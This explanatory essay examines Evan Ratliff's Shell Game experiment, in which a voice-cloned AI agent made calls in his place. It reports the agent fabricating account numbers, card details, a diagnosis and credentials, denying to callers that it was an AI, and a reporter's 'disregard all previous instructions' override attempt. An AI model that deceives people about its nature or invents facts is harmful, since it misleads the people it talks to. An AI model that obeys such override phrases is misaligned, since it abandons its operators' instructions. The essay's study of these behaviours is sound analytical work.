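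It is also cheaper. Vapi's *Pricing* lists about 1 cent a minute for transcription, 0.8 to 4.5 cents for an OpenAI model and 1.5 to 2.4 cents for an ElevenLabs voice. If the platform fee is still the 5 cents that Vapi's support service quoted in 2025, the total is 8 to 13 cents a minute, before any charge for the phone line. Actual bills may be higher. Vapi had shown modern-teal an estimate of 19 cents a minute for the agent, but its longer calls cost up to 30. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists the speech-to-speech model at 5 cents a minute, with the text model behind it billed separately.

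The biggest change is that getting started now takes less work. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking in February 2026 that he had just cloned someone's voice and connected it to a phone line in about 15 minutes, using a minute or two of audio. But he had two years of practice by then, he was describing an instant clone, and 15 minutes would not have been enough time to write an 8,000-word autobiography for it.

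## Spring and summer 2024: what the calls revealed about the clone

### Customer service

When the agent was left to choose its own problem for the customer service calls, it made up slow internet, a delayed parcel and unrecognised card charges. When it reached a company that helps people get out of timeshares, it said it owned a fully paid-off one in Cancún.

The agent told these stories because its prompt had asked for a made-up problem. Customer service workers also wanted account details, and the agent had none, so it made them up. It gave its postcode as 12345, or as 90210, the Beverly Hills code made famous by a 1990s television series. When a worker couldn't find account number 123456789, the agent changed it to 987654321. It gave the credit card company Discover a full card number, and the representative pointed out that Discover cards start with 6011.

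In every later kind of call, the agent fabricated details to keep the conversation going. Ratliff remarks in Shell Game that the words "I don't know that" did not seem to be in the agent's vocabulary. In the text an LLM learns from, a number usually follows a request for an account number. The agent probably kept choosing strings like 12345 because they stand in for real numbers on many sample forms.

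The clone's made-up details held up only when nobody could check them. The timeshare representative had no records to compare, so he accepted the resort's name and asked about the loan. The details failed with Discover's representative, who could check them against a database.

When Discover's automated line asked the agent for the last four digits of its Social Security number, the agent refused on privacy grounds, even though Ratliff hadn't given it a number. It was probably imitating a cautious customer, just as it imitated a cooperative one when it read out the card number.

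The agent failed to get through phone menus for the simpler reason that they required a key press and it replied in sentences. The same problem later ruined its first appointment with a therapist.

### Scam callers

To attract scammers, Ratliff entered his new phone number on sites offering insurance quotes, raffles and coupons, and had the agent call known scam numbers. Calls started coming in after about a week. He had prompted the agent to be chatty and interested in whatever the caller was offering, and some callers noticed nothing unusual, including a man selling home warranties who took down its name.

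The agent's behaviour was hard to predict, even with the same prompt. When a caller told the agent it had won $5.5 million, a Mercedes and $25,000 a month for life, it suggested finding the real winner. When the same outfit called again, the agent asked how to claim the prize and said it had pen and paper ready.

Ratliff had told the agent not to admit that it was an AI. When one caller asked "What are you?", it repeated that it was Evan Ratliff. But it told a woman selling health insurance, who had asked if it was a robot, that it was a "human like voice AI agent", and then confirmed that it was an AI.

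Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, later suggested that such lapses happen because Ratliff's prompt asks a trained AI assistant to act as Evan, and after a while it starts to sound like an assistant again. Ratliff said that sounded right. The explanation also fits the agent's habit of asking scammers "How can I assist you today?"

Giving the agent something to say seems to have worked better than forbidding it to admit it was an AI. Ratliff later set up a phone line on which the agent surveyed the public about AI. If callers asked whether they were talking to an AI, the prompt supplied a reply about how we all wear masks.

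Some of the callers were AI agents, including the health insurance seller with the looping background noise. It introduced itself as Steve Wilson and, moments later, as Steve Brown. Ratliff's agent at first declined to state its income, and Steve said it didn't qualify. Ratliff's agent eventually agreed that it earned less than $50,000, and Steve transferred it to the benefits department. Neither agent could tell that the other's answers were worthless. Ratliff says in Shell Game that when two AIs talk, "in some sense no time is really passing".

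The scam line was still running in February 2026, when Ratliff said that many calls now began with an AI that handed over to a human. At one point he had the agent refuse to discuss anything but classic rock. He estimated that roughly one caller in 50 went along, perhaps hoping to get back to the sales pitch.

### Clones talking to clones

When Ratliff had two of his clones phone each other, they made up a shared past, including a barbecue and a park they used to visit, and arranged to meet there to take photographs. When they compared families, both gave the same names for their wife and children, and neither remarked on it.

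The clones' LLMs received only text, so they couldn't detect the shared voice. The children's names were in that text, but the clones didn't react to them, most likely because Ratliff had told each clone to have a friendly conversation with a friend. In friendly small talk, people usually answer a remark about children with one about their own. Hardly anyone says "those are my children's names", because that coincidence is so rare.

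Ratliff tried to make the clones notice that they shared an identity. He changed the prompts so that one would ask if anything seemed strange, but the other blamed the call quality. When one asked whether the other had stolen its identity, the other denied it. The first apologised for being paranoid, and they went back to asking what was new. Ratliff said on Clearer Thinking that a child would have spotted the coincidence. The calls don't prove that the LLMs couldn't, though, because their task on the phone was to keep chatting. The same LLM might well have spotted it if someone had given it a transcript and asked what was odd.

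The clones were just as agreeable when Ratliff told one of them to have a dispute with its friend. They always made up unless he told them not to. They apologised, promised to communicate better and planned lunch, often without settling what the dispute was about.

In Shell Game, Ratliff distinguishes this sort of invention from what AI researchers call hallucination, in which a model gets a checkable fact wrong. His agent also hallucinated, telling a scammer that it was 45 and then giving a birth date that made it 46. But there is no correct answer to what a clone did last weekend. Ratliff compares it to a childhood friend who makes up stories about summer camp to have something to say. By 2026 he preferred the word confabulation, which doctors use when patients with memory damage are asked what they had for breakfast and say eggs because eggs go with breakfast. He added that newer models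 had become somewhat better at saying "I don't know".

Hours of listening may also have affected Ratliff's own speech. He says on the show that he began to sound flatter, and that his wife asked him over dinner if he was "being the AI". He later told FARSIGHT that any changes in how he talked were too small for him to notice.

### Therapy

Ratliff wrote the autobiography for the therapy sessions to stop the agent from making up problems. The agent first talked to several AI therapists and sometimes confused them. When one built by an anonymous Reddit user asked, "How are you coping?", the agent repeated the question instead of answering it. The therapist then began describing its own stress, and the two swapped roles for a few turns.

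The human therapist was much better at managing the agent. She steered it through its interruptions and remembered which exercises they had already done. But Ratliff says in Shell Game that her good questions also pushed it to look for deeper problems than the autobiography contained. Listening in on mute, he complained that it was "going past the document" and becoming more intense than he was.

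At one point she asked about earlier diagnoses. The agent named a personality trait that the autobiography didn't mention and said that a previous professional had pointed it out. Ratliff half recognised himself in the trait and could see how the LLM might have inferred it from what he had written about his work, but the agent had made up the professional's opinion.

Ratliff wondered whether the LLM had inferred something about him that he couldn't see. That is possible, but the trait is common among people who worry about their work, so it would have been a safe guess for many clients. The autobiography also made the fabrication harder to catch. Anyone would suspect a postcode of 12345, but an invented diagnosis among true details sounds plausible, and only Ratliff could tell that it was false.

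### Work

From April, Ratliff also had the agent join work calls in his place. Asked whether it fooled his colleagues, he answers in Shell Game's *My Digital Twin* (2024), "For the most part, no." But they often noticed that something was wrong without immediately realising it was an AI.

The agent did best when it had one thing to find out. It asked a former colleague of Ratliff's whether she would run the show's trailer in her podcast feed, and she agreed. When it then asked what she needed from Ratliff, she said, "What is this weird recording?" The agent treated her question as a topic of conversation and suggested that the recording might be someone recounting their past experiences. She called it "mildly terrifying" and hung up.

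The clone did badly on a conference call where it only had to listen. It kept announcing that it was just there to listen, and it commented on what other people said. A voice agent replies when someone stops talking, which works on a call between two people but not in a meeting.

The call to his lawyer friend about robocall rules went much better. The friend recognised the clone immediately and teased it, but it kept returning to the question and got a useful answer while Ratliff was outside having lunch. Ratliff thought the conversation was about as good as one he would have had himself, and shorter, since he would have spent another 20 minutes on politics. The clone correctly said that the two had known each other since junior high school, which was in the autobiography. When the friend joked that Ratliff had sabotaged his chances of making the school basketball team, the clone claimed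 to remember the game.

Its interview with Nikhil Gupta of Vapi also produced usable answers, even though the clone missed follow-up questions. Gupta told the clone that the pace of change was "mostly scary", and said much the same to Ratliff, who called him right after. Ratliff thought Gupta might have spoken more emotionally to the clone, perhaps because people feel freer when nobody is really listening. He also pointed out that the clone had asked first, and one interview isn't enough to tell which explains the difference.

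Ratliff told Radiolab that he lost close to 90 percent of the time he might have saved. He spent some of it correcting the agent's mistakes, and some apologising to people and asking to use the recordings. A company that announced its AI at the start of a call wouldn't have to apologise for it, but it would still have to correct the mistakes.

### The Semafor interview

The agent's mistakes mattered more when it spoke to a reporter. Shortly before the show began, Reed Albergotti of Semafor called to interview Ratliff and got the agent. He noticed the delay and asked if he would be talking to the clone. The agent told him that he was talking to the real Evan, who had "saved the AI clone for the podcast experiment".

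Albergotti then told the clone to disregard all its previous instructions, a trick that can make an LLM abandon its prompt. The clone gave its wrong answer about which model it ran on, then listed the six episode titles. Ratliff calls all six fabricated, but the sixth, "The Future Isn't Real", is the title of the last episode, released the following month. Ratliff may have liked the clone's suggestion, or the phrase may have been in the episode summaries he had given it.

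When Albergotti asked the agent to list the US presidents alphabetically, it did so in about ten seconds, though Radiolab's transcript has only one Adams. Albergotti wrote that the agent was easily tricked, and Ratliff also presents the command as a way to take control of it. The recording is less clear, because the agent was still playing Evan. It first objected that the presidents were off topic, and when Albergotti praised its speed, it credited "all that investigative work". An LLM trained to be helpful might have listed the presidents without the command, and Albergotti didn't ask for the list before giving it.

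His broader objection was that such an early technology may lead a journalist to ask the wrong questions. Ratliff didn't answer it directly, but he gave what amounts to a reply when he spoke to Radiolab that September. He said he had wanted to understand the discomfort people would feel as agents became common, and that companies were already replacing people with agents because the agents did many things well enough. Neither point depends on the 2024 clone being a good guide to later ones.

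Some of Ratliff's findings have dated, as Albergotti predicted. The long delay that gave the clone away has been partly solved, but fabrication has lasted longer. For the show's second season, in 2025, Ratliff created an AI "chief executive" that claimed to have studied at Stanford and worked at two start-ups, though none of this was in its prompt. The system saved these claims to the agent's memory file, and the agent repeated them in later conversations as part of its past.

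### Friends

Ratliff's friends had more reason than anyone to expect the real Evan, because the calls came from his number or they had dialled it themselves. One, a fellow football fan, noticed that the clone was speaking in "bite size chunks", guessed that it was an AI, and was delighted, calling the exchange the greatest conversation of his life. Another swore at the clone. Several said it sounded like Evan, but far too eager.

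A writer friend of Ratliff's told the clone, "I feel so lonely." Ratliff says in Shell Game that this expressed something he had been unable to name. Talking to the clone was like talking to a mirror, however well it spoke. Gupta had suggested that voice agents could comfort lonely people, but this friend had called to speak to Ratliff in particular and reached the clone instead.

The most painful call was to a friend who never worked out that he was talking to an AI. He had just met the US men's football team by chance and was excited to tell Ratliff. The agent's stock enthusiasm ("insane", "incredible") sounded to him like sarcasm. Then it got his name wrong and suggested plans for Thursday after saying it would arrive on Friday. Other friends could tell from such flaws that they were talking to a machine, but he became convinced that Ratliff was in trouble. He wondered if Ratliff was on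 drugs, had been kidnapped or was having a breakdown, and asked, "Can I help you?"

A friend who works as a therapist and coach had the longest-lasting reaction. He detected the clone, but when the real Ratliff called soon afterwards, he was only about 90 percent sure who it was. A month or two later, he still felt a "fundamental distrust" whenever they talked. A test of whether he spotted the fake would not measure this partial loss of confidence in Ratliff's real voice.

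### Was anyone fooled?

In the first episode, Ratliff proposes asking instead whether the clone "met or violated the expectations" of the person it was talking to. He argues that people trust by default that a voice on the phone is human, truthful and not about to say something bizarre. If nothing clearly breaks that trust, they treat the voice as real, whatever they privately believe.

Ratliff told FARSIGHT that most strangers probably thought the clone was an odd but real person, while most of his colleagues knew something was wrong. A telemarketer expects little of the person who picks up, but an old friend knows how Ratliff jokes and how eager he usually sounds, so the same agent could fool the telemarketer and not the friend.

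The test is less useful for predicting how people will behave. The clone clearly violated the worried friend's expectations, but he kept believing it was human. Gupta and the lawyer knew it was an AI and talked to it anyway. Ratliff's test does not distinguish between what people notice, what they believe and whether they keep talking.

The published extracts don't show how common each outcome was, and Ratliff gives no count of how many people noticed. He also didn't make matching calls himself, which would have shown how often people find the real Ratliff strange. He says that most callers to his survey line never noticed anything, but some may have had doubts and been too polite to mention them. One woman told the agent that it sounded a little like AI, then rang back a minute later to apologise in case she had insulted a person.

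Controlled studies can test the voice alone. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played listeners recordings of real and AI-generated speech. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified AI voices only about 60 percent of the time, while random guessing between real and AI would be right 50 percent of the time.

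*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, published in PLOS ONE in September 2025, found that listeners tended to label clones as human. Overall, the clones didn't seem more human than real voices, but some seemed more human than the person they copied. The researchers used cheap cloning from limited audio, so their clones were closer to Ratliff's $5 instant clone than to his professional one.

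Practice may not help listeners much. In a March 2026 study, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but didn't make them any better at identifying it.

These results suggest that the sound of the clone's voice rarely gave it away. Ratliff's friends could also go by the pauses, the repetition, the constant cheerfulness and the mistakes about their own lives. A listener can't pick up any of these from a short recording of a stranger. But people in an experiment know that some of the voices are fake, and someone answering the phone usually isn't listening for that. Detection in daily life could therefore be worse than 60 percent when the conversation goes smoothly.

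Ratliff's clone passed the voice check on his own bank account, a test that involves almost no conversation. He doesn't say how many attempts it took, and a single account is weak evidence about banks in general. When Greenberg suggested that voice identification was "basically dead", Ratliff was more cautious and called it an arms race, since banks are probably adding software to detect AI voices.
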